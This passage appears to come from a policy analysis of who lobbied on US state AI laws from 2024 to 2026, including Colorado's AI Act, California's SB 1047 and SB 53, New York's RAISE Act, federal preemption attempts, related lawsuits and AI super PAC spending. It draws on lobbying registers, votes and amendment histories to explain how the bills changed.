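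FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists roughly 90 clients from the lobbying register once duplicate names are merged. Consumer Reports was the only one recorded as supporting the bill, and about fifteen opposed it at some point, including four unions and several chambers of commerce. Nearly all the rest were recorded as "amending" or "monitoring", which the CHORUS dataset would score as neutral. This last group included Google, Microsoft, Meta, two airlines, several insurers and a national association of landscapers.

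The register also shows that some groups changed their positions. The AFL-CIO moved from opposing the bill to seeking amendments on the day of the House hearing, and to monitoring it two days later. Verizon dropped its opposition on 1 May and asked for amendments instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce registered its opposition on 7 May, the day before the final votes, and a national technology association did so on 24 May, a week after the governor signed the bill.

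On 8 May, the House passed the bill 41 to 22 and the Senate gave final approval 28 to 7, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Senate had also voted 35 to 0 that day to accept the House's amendments, but that vote does not show unanimous support for the bill itself.

### From reservations to replacement

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat who had founded technology companies, signed the bill on 17 May "with reservations". In a letter to legislators, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and urged them to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect in February 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. The Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups had wanted a veto, Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. In June, Polis,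 Rodriguez and the attorney general promised to revise the law.

A state task force considering revisions to the law finished its work in early 2025 without resolving the main disputes. R Street blamed groups that wanted stricter rules, saying they had resisted every attempt to soften the law. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, consumer and labour groups said that large technology companies and venture capital investors had "moved the goalposts during negotiations". Rodriguez introduced a revision that spring. The Colorado Technology Association testified against it (Colorado General Assembly, 2025), and it failed.

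Polis called a special session in August 2025, and legislators introduced four bills. Two would have repealed most or all of the law, one would have limited it to employment and public safety, and Rodriguez's would have rewritten it to focus on disclosure. More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios analysis quoted in Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. Legislators could not agree on a rewrite during the six-day session, so they amended Rodriguez's bill to delay the law until 30 June 2026, according to Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

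By then, several groups had changed sides or hardened their positions:

| Group | On the original bill in 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AFL-CIO | Opposed it, then asked for amendments, then monitored | Argued in 2025 against delaying or substantially changing the law |
| Consumer Reports | Supported it | Joined the AFL-CIO's argument against delay |
| ACLU of Colorado | Asked for amendments | Supported Rodriguez's rewrite when he introduced it in August 2025, and his replacement bill in 2026 |
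| Colorado Technology Association | Asked for amendments | Opposed Rodriguez's revision in spring 2025 |

The law never took effect. The AI company xAI challenged it in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April 2026. Three days later, a judge suspended enforcement at the parties' request, LawFuel reported. Legislators then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

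The replacement law removes the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Companies must still keep records and tell people when they use automated systems in important decisions, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The first committee to consider the bill approved it 5 to 0. The near-unanimous votes came after two years of argument and the removal of the duties that companies disliked most, so they reflect a different kind of agreement from the Illinois committee's silence in 2019.

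### Virginia's veto and Texas's rewrite

Virginia's HB 2094 was based on the same group of related drafts. Democrats controlled both houses and passed it in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. Youngkin argued that it would discourage investment and burden small firms without large legal departments. The Chamber of Progress had estimated that complying would cost AI developers nearly $30 million. Opponents needed to persuade only the governor, and they could point to Colorado as a warning, as R Street did.

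In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, first proposed duties much like Colorado's for companies that made or used high-risk systems. The proposal drew widespread opposition, and on 14 March 2025 he introduced a new version, HB 149, without most of those duties. Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June.

The Texas law forbids companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves or others. A discriminatory result is not enough on its own to prove intent. This makes the law much easier to comply with, because a company that doesn't intend to discriminate has no general duty to test whether its system does so by accident. It also makes it much harder for a rejected job applicant to show that a company broke the law.

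### Agreement, vague wording or late costs?

The earliest laws may have passed quietly because people agreed with them. This explanation fits best for deepfakes and for simple notices about AI. It fits less well for automated decisions in general, because the Illinois and Idaho bills lost support, or risked losing it, as soon as they required companies to prove or report anything about bias.

Vague wording may have helped some bills, since legislators with different aims could read the same text differently. In Colorado, it drew opposition. Companies have reason to lobby when they can't tell whether a law covers them, and small and mid-sized technology companies complained to legislators that the bill's duties were "vague and overbroad". Senator Kevin Van Winkle, who voted against the bill in committee, pointed to confusion over its definitions.

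The lobbying register suggests that large companies noticed the costs of Colorado's law before the deadline was near. About 90 clients had lobbyists on the bill in spring 2024, and the count for August 2025 was only somewhat higher, although the two counts may not use the same method. Smaller companies may have learned of the costs later. In their June 2024 letter, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general wrote that many local businesses had raised concerns since the signing.

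The long wait before the law took effect may explain more. At the first hearing, Rodriguez told the committee that legislators would have another year to "come back and do tweaks". A company that expected another chance to change the law had less reason to fight hard to defeat the bill, and could ask for amendments while keeping good relations with the Senate's majority leader. As the effective date approached without a revision, waiting became much riskier for that company.

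## Who took part in the first frontier AI bills?

The first frontier AI bills put their main duties on a handful of developers, whereas Colorado's AI law covered companies that use AI in important decisions, which gave airlines, insurers and hospitals a reason to hire lobbyists. The public stood to gain protection from disasters that had not happened and might never happen. Wilson's typology classes this as entrepreneurial politics, so someone else had to speak for the public. In California, AI safety groups, which work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, did this and helped propose the bills.

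### SB 1047 and its growing list of opponents

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group.

The March version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to others that could be expected to perform about as well. Before training such a model, a developer had to consider whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone make a biological weapon or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. A developer that couldn't rule this out had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. The developer could not train or release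 the model if an unreasonable risk remained. For a first violation, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour.

For the hearing on 2 April, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed 38 supporters besides the sponsors. About a dozen were AI safety organisations, including student groups at Harvard and MIT. Most of the rest were small technology companies, and a few were investment funds. The only labour organisation on the list was a district council of iron workers, although staff wrote that a "host of tech companies and labor organizations" backed the bill.

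All nine opponents of the bill were trade or business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Association of National Advertisers. No frontier developer appears under its own name on either side. Large technology companies belong to or fund several of these groups, so they could oppose the bill without signing a letter themselves.

Opponents became more visible after the Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised a letter from more than 100 founders. Meta, Google and OpenAI also sent letters criticising the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that by late August, OpenAI, Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on it. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also publicly opposed the bill.

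The bill also gained some prominent supporters. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed it in August. In September, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign it. The legislature had finished voting by then, so no committee list includes them.

Opposition to SB 1047 appeared in the public debate before it appeared in legislators' votes. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill 8 to 0. Its *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) show that the committee's three Republicans did not vote on the bill, although all three voted for other bills that day. The next committee passed it 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The final votes in late August were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation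 for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### What the amendments and the veto responded to

On its advocacy site, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements "confusing and infeasible" (CalChamber, 2024). It objected to requiring a safety finding from developers before training began, and argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. The Chamber of Progress said the bill favoured the largest existing models, and models built on them, over new competitors. Wiener replied that the duties would apply to only a few developers, whose models cost more than $100 million to train.

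By June, Wiener had amended the bill to cover a new model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million. The requirement to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled. This addressed open-source developers' fear that the bill would force them to build a kill switch into every copy people downloaded.

The privacy committee then made the bill stricter in some ways. The safety finding had become an optional "limited duty exemption" for models no more capable than ones already known to lack dangerous abilities. The committee removed this exemption (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). That ended the determination that the Chamber of Commerce disliked, but left every covered model subject to the full duties. The committee also added outside audits from 2028 and a five-member board with seats for the AI industry,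 academia and the open-source community. In CalMatters' hearing transcript, Wiener accepts these changes and thanks the committee's staff.

Developers had more success in August, when the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee with "some significant amendments", according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Wiener dropped the new state division that would have overseen developers, but kept the board. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", removed the threat of perjury charges and limited when the attorney general could seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

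Anthropic had proposed several of these changes in a July letter. Fortune reported that Anthropic became more supportive after Wiener adopted some of them. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it wasn't certain. OpenAI still objected, arguing that Congress should make the rules, which no amendment to a state bill could have resolved.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. CalChamber and its allies, who wanted fewer duties, had also argued against using a model's size to measure its risk, although taken literally that argument supports covering more models.

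Newsom rejected the opponents' other main argument, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The overlap between his reasoning and theirs therefore shows which of their arguments he found useful, but not who persuaded him. The public record does not include the calls and meetings in his office that September.

### SB 53 before and after the duties

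After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047. The group took comments on a draft in March 2025 and published its final report in June.

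Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, before the report came out. Its first version contained two parts of SB 1047: protection for employees who warn about dangers, and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Chamber of Progress had praised CalCompute even while opposing SB 1047. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) recorded 16 supporters and no timely opposition. Seven of the 16, including two of the three sponsors, had also supported SB 1047 a year earlier. The third sponsor, the Secure AI Project, was new.

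On 8 July, after the expert report came out, Wiener added duties on large developers. The table compares the versions of the bill. It counts Encode once, although it appears under three names in the Assembly's lists.

| Version | Main contents | Supporters | Opponents | Vote |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | 16 | None received in time | 13–0 in Senate Judiciary; 37–0 in the Senate |
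| July 2025 | Adds published safety protocols, a report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents | 38 | Two opposed; four opposed unless amended | 10–0 in Assembly Privacy |
| September 2025 | Keeps these duties in a narrower form | 54 | Five opposed; four opposed unless amended | 45–7 in the Assembly |

The Senate voted 37 to 0 for the bill before it contained the duties that later made it controversial. Staff printed that vote at the top of the July and September analyses, as California's format requires, so a reader could easily mistake it for unanimous support for those duties.

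Another reason for the silence in April was that the bill then did little more than protect whistleblowers at companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. Once Wiener added the duties, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups asked for changes. These were established lobbying organisations, and several had fought SB 1047, so they had not needed time to learn about the subject or organise.

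Both sides used the expert report to support their case. The Secure AI Project and its allies quoted it on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition quoted its warnings about judging risk by a developer's size and about publishing too much detail on security weaknesses. Legislators now had a text that neither side wanted to reject, which they had lacked when they considered SB 1047.

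In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) again strengthened Wiener's bill. It proposed annual independent audits from 2030, comparing companies that assess themselves to students grading their own exams. It also proposed a duty to report imminent dangers within 24 hours, and lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that defined a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50. To protect small start-ups, it limited the duties to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Staff noted that Anthropic had recently suggested this threshold. The company had therefore helped to shape the bill, though it was not yet listed as a supporter.

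### Who asked for the September changes?

Wiener narrowed the bill again on 5 September. In its next analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes and said legislators had made them "to address opposition concerns", but did not say which opponent had asked for which change. The table compares the main changes with the July letters that staff reproduced. "The coalition" means the Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups that wrote with it.

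| September change | Matching request in the July letters |
|---|---|
| The attorney general can no longer change who the law covers; a state department makes recommendations instead | Yes. The coalition objected to giving the attorney general this power |
| The definition of "catastrophic risk" absorbs the separate term "dangerous capability" | Yes. The coalition called the overlapping terms confusing |
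| Contractors lose the new whistleblower protection | Partly. The coalition objected to defining contractors as employees, but suggested another term that would still have covered them |
| The law excludes publicly available information, lawful federal activity and cases where a model did not contribute materially | Yes. The coalition listed all three, among other exclusions |
| A company can publish its report as part of a model card, a document many developers already release | Yes. The coalition wanted to rely on model cards |
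| The ban on false statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | Partly. The coalition wanted the ban to require intent |
| Assessments of models used inside a company go to the state in confidence instead of to the public | Partly. The coalition wanted less detailed disclosure |
| No independent audits | No |
| Revenue threshold rises from $100 million to $500 million | No. The coalition argued against thresholds based on size |
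| Maximum penalty falls from $10 million to $1 million | No |
| Cities and counties cannot pass their own rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk | No |

The coalition's requests were specific, and the September text met so many of them that coincidence is unlikely. Still, a match does not prove that a letter caused a change, since several groups may have asked for the same thing and staff may have had the idea themselves.

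Some of the most important changes have no match. The July letters could not have asked for the removal of audits or a lower penalty, because the committee added the audits and the penalty amounts after receiving the letters. Someone probably asked later, in a meeting or an unpublished letter. Commenters on the expert group's draft had warned that few qualified AI auditors existed, but the committee did not name those commenters. The higher revenue threshold is harder to explain, because in September the coalition was still complaining that the bill covered only large developers.

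The cut in the maximum penalty also helped developers less than it appears to, because the maximum for minor violations rose. Under the July plan, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that repeatedly and knowingly broke the law in a way that endangered life or risked a catastrophe. An accidental and harmless violation, such as publishing a document late, carried a maximum penalty of $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it. The September text set a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, and removed the 30-day period. The coalition complained that a paperwork error could lead to a $1 million fine, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

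Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 appears in the September analysis. The company wrote that it would prefer federal rules but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It also said the law would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did, and would stop competition from pushing companies to cut back on safety.

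The letter is consistent with both sincere concern about safety and commercial self-interest. A law that requires what a company already does costs it little and prevents rivals from saving money by doing less. Anthropic's support is therefore good evidence that one developer found the duties affordable, but weaker evidence that they would change how Anthropic behaved.

The official lists were out of date by the final votes. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) checked its list on 9 September and left out Anthropic, which the Assembly committee listed two days later. It also left out the Chamber of Progress, although it printed the group's letter as the argument against SB 53. In the letter, the group attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in the spring version of the bill but not in the July or September versions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025,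 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. AI safety groups backed it, while technology trade groups and investors opposed it. A list of supporters and opponents like California's is hard to assemble because New York's lobbying reports leave out clients' positions.

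The two states influenced each other. When California's privacy committee added audits to SB 53 in July 2025, its staff relied partly on New York's RAISE Act. But their footnote linked to an early print of the New York bill, and New York legislators had already removed the audit requirement before passing it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, a common arrangement in New York. They passed the agreed changes in early 2026.

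| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act after the 2026 amendments | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers have the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
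| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

The amendments turned a law that could stop a release into a transparency law, which requires developers to disclose their safety practices but does not prescribe them. Developers wanted states to have similar rules, and OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of the act after Hochul agreed to the changes. As with SB 1047, the decisive bargaining centred on the governor, so the positions recorded for the June votes are a poor guide to who influenced the final law.

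### Utah and Illinois in 2026

In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, proposed HB 286. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. A House committee supported it unanimously. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leaders that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed to pass. The federal government was now opposing state bills while Congress was still debating whether to preempt them.

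Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for some catastrophic harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This made the bill largely permissive, whereas most frontier bills are restrictive. OpenAI supported it and Anthropic opposed it. Developers' positions therefore depend on the bill and can differ between companies, so the AI industry is not a single participant.

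In the Illinois dispute, Anthropic and AI safety groups argued against a liability shield before anyone had suffered the harms it covered. This also suggests that people harmed by AI are sometimes represented when the first laws are written.

### Who was rarely there?

Anthropic is the only frontier developer in California's records for SB 53. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do not appear, but they were active in other ways. OpenAI, for example, wrote to Governor Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European agreements. The September text of the bill partly met this request by letting the state designate federal rules that could substitute for its own incident reporting.

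Labour's role grew between the two California bills. In April 2024, the iron workers were the only union body listed on SB 1047. By September 2025, the state's main federation of unions and the service workers' union SEIU were also supporting SB 53. That bill gave unions three of the 14 seats on the body that would plan CalCompute, but it did not address AI replacing workers. The University of California, another supporter, also had a stake in the bill, which favoured putting CalCompute there and allowed the university to accept private donations for it.

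Parents' and young people's groups got involved in SB 53 late. These groups, including Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Young People's Alliance, made up about half of the 16 names that staff added between July and September. Many had already campaigned against social media companies.

Almost no organisations that might have to deal with a disaster took part. Both bills concerned cyberattacks and biological weapons, but no hospital association, power company, water agency, bank or insurer appears on the April 2024 list for SB 1047 or on any of the lists for SB 53. Hospitals and insurers had lobbied on Colorado's law, so they knew how to take part in debates over AI. Colorado's bill would have cost them money, whereas California's would only have reduced a risk that seemed remote. Nevada's truckers had treated driverless vehicles as a similarly remote concern in 2011.

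No city, county or association of local governments is on the September list either, although SB 53 took away some of their power to regulate. Legislators added the clause limiting that power less than a week before the last committee hearing, and few cities had plans to regulate frontier developers anyway. The record doesn't show whether local governments accepted the clause or never noticed it.

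### Do AI safety groups represent the public?

One reading is that AI safety groups represent a diffuse interest. Preventing a catastrophe would benefit millions of people, but Olson's theory predicts that few of them would pay to be represented. Donors paid instead. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave the Center for AI Safety millions of dollars. The Future of Life Institute, which supported both California bills, received a very large cryptocurrency donation from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

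On the other reading, these groups are a concentrated interest. Their staff share beliefs that most of the public has never examined, and laws on catastrophic risk bring the groups work, influence and grants. Critics of SB 1047 argued that the bill's audits could bring customers to Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company co-founded by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks gave up his shares in July 2024. Some donors also have ties to developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first major funding round, and Moskovitz was another early investor.

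These ties justify asking who pays for testimony, but they do not explain well how the groups acted on SB 53. Independent audits were the part of the bill most likely to create paid work for safety experts. Legislators removed them in September, and the sponsors continued to support the bill. The sponsors may have accepted what they could get, but a group seeking business for auditors would have had much less reason to keep campaigning.

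The sponsors are probably best described as *policy entrepreneurs* with unusually rich donors. They spoke for a real public interest, but neither the public nor a large membership chose them, and they decided which of the public's interests to press. SB 53 addresses events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It offers much less to someone who loses a job to AI or receives harmful advice from a chatbot. Groups concerned with those harms joined the coalition, but mostly after the sponsors had decided what the bill was about.

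## Where does opposition go when it is missing from the hearing?

After a state passes an AI law, its opponents can ask Congress to override it, ask a judge to strike it down, or spend money against the legislators who wrote it. Congress, the courts and elections are all venues, meaning places where people can make, change or block a rule. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called looking for a friendlier venue "venue shopping". Groups can look for another venue after losing at a hearing or after skipping it.

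### When is it better to wait?

Suppose a bill would cost a company $10 million if it became law, and has a 20% chance of passing. The company can spend $100,000 opposing it at the hearing, which would lower that chance to 15%. If the bill passes, the company can spend $1 million on a lawsuit with an even chance of overturning the law before it does any damage.

| Strategy | Average cost to the company |
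|---|---:|
| Do nothing | $2.0 million |
| Oppose the bill at the hearing only | $1.6 million |
| Skip the hearing, and sue if the bill passes | $1.2 million |
| Oppose the bill, and sue if it passes | $1.0 million |

The company does best by testifying against the bill and suing if it passes. But the option to sue makes testimony less valuable, because it cuts the average cost of a passed law from $10 million to $6 million. Lowering the bill's chances by five points is then worth $300,000 instead of $500,000. If testimony would lower them by only one point, it would be worth $60,000, less than the $100,000 it costs, and the company should skip the hearing and wait to sue.

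Most bills fail even when opponents do nothing, which gives opponents another reason to wait. One act of Congress can override many state laws, so a federal campaign may cost less than opposing bills in dozens of states. Testifying can annoy a committee chair or draw attention to a dispute that a company would rather keep quiet. Opponents also don't have to testify against a statute before suing over it. Agency rules are different, since federal courts often refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised during the comment period.

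Waiting to oppose a law is riskier when it takes effect quickly or when companies must spend heavily to prepare for it. Waiting may also leave opponents with weaker options. A judge can't strike down a law just because it is unwise, and changing a law is usually harder than stopping a bill, as the drivers' unions found in Nevada and California.

A group that appears late may have chosen to wait, or may have only just found out. Lobbying reports can help show which. If a client reported monitoring a bill before the vote, as dozens did in Colorado, it knew about the bill. If a group complains only after a regulator first contacts it, it more likely found out late. Its behaviour on the next similar bill is also evidence, because a group that missed the first bill by accident should start attending hearings, while one that did well by waiting has reason to wait again.

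### Congress and the White House

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, which passed the House 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said in June that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had. Legislators, like outside groups, can evidently learn of a provision late.

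Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft urged senators to pass the moratorium. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for federal rules that would preempt state ones. The moratorium's opponents included 40 attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, 260 state legislators, child-safety groups and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Musicians wanted to protect Tennessee's 2024 law against copying people's voices, and Marsha Blackburn, one of the state's senators, led the effort to remove the moratorium.

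The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz had been negotiating a five-year version until the day before, so the vote exaggerates how much senators agreed. Still, existing state laws had given musicians and state officials something specific to defend, much as Leech and her co-authors would predict.

Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill later that year, and failed again. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so Trump instead directed the attorney general to set up a litigation task force to challenge those "inconsistent" with a national policy of light regulation, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. He also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states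 with "onerous" AI laws.

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026, Broadband Breakfast (2026) reported. The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline to publish a list of onerous laws, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

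On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal AI bill. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would also face audits twice a year.

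Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft. An AI safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Yet the draft included audits, which California legislators had removed from SB 53 the previous September. Supporters of stricter rules can therefore also turn to Congress for something they lost in a state, although this draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years.

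In July, the administration cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination in a published proposal directed at state AI laws. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the ban. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption effort since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This shows that a consumer group can also follow a dispute between venues, although it has to watch several at once.

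By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general preemption law. Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected state rules to keep differing but thought the new Congress might also set a federal standard.

### The courts

A single person can start a lawsuit, which makes courts useful to people with little influence in a legislature. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her presidential campaign. Governor Newsom said that manipulating a voice this way should be illegal and that he would soon sign a bill banning it. On 17 September, he signed AB 2839, which let people sue over deceptive election deepfakes, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label them. Kohls sued the same day, and the social media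 company X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee also brought challenges.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 that October, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025, he struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He also struck down AB 2839 that month for violating the First Amendment.

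Both bills had passed the Assembly before Kohls posted the video that made him a target, so he had not planned to skip the hearings and sue later. X is harder to classify, since a large social media company could have followed the bills from the start.

Waiting too long to sue after a law passes can also weaken the case. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted too much speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

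The judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also found no irreparable harm but didn't assess whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed. In January 2025, another Minnesota judge had refused to suspend the state's election-deepfake law, partly because a legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months. Both judges counted the delay from when the state passed the law, and neither penalised the challengers for missing a hearing.

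In its challenge to Colorado's AI law, xAI argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by compelling the company to change what its chatbot said. The Justice Department added that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

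Trump's order had emphasised the burden of differing state rules on companies operating nationwide. But Jenner & Block noted that the Justice Department's complaint did not mention the Colorado law's effects on other states. The complaint did cite the administration's AI policy, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Colorado's legislators replaced the law before any judge ruled on these arguments, so the suit may have strengthened companies' bargaining position without establishing that the law was invalid.

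xAI also sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets and compel it to speak.

Trade associations can spread the cost of suing among their members. One, NetChoice, had filed 10 suits against new state laws and won temporary injunctions in nine, according to LexisNexis' *NetChoice's Leadership of Tech's Legal Fights with States*. Those suits mostly concerned social media and children's online safety. Laws on how a bank uses AI, for example, may restrict speech much less and so be harder to overturn.

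### Elections

Opponents can also try to replace the legislators who write AI laws, or discourage others from writing them. They mostly do this through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) that industry-backed super PACs aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. Opposing groups soon formed their own, and Gage sorted the main ones into three camps in *The AI Factions* (2026).

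| Super PACs | Aim | Main sources of money | Results in the 2026 general election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national law | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Lost its three main competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic gave a related nonprofit $40 million; Amodei and other Anthropic staff gave to the super PACs | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
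| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Making AI-industry money politically toxic | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten of the candidates they targeted lost |

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's $40 million should not count as election spending because the company barred the nonprofit from spending it on elections. Estimates of actual spending vary. One tracker, used in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), puts it at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Another puts it at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups seeking light regulation and $44.4 million from their opponents. By the second count, the industry's critics outspent it, although some of the critics' money came from AI company employees.

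The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The industry helped defeat Bores, but the winner didn't clearly oppose regulation either. The result may still discourage state legislators who hope to run for Congress from writing AI laws.

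Other sponsors of state AI laws did better. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support. So did Manny Rutinel, one of the House sponsors of Colorado's 2024 law.

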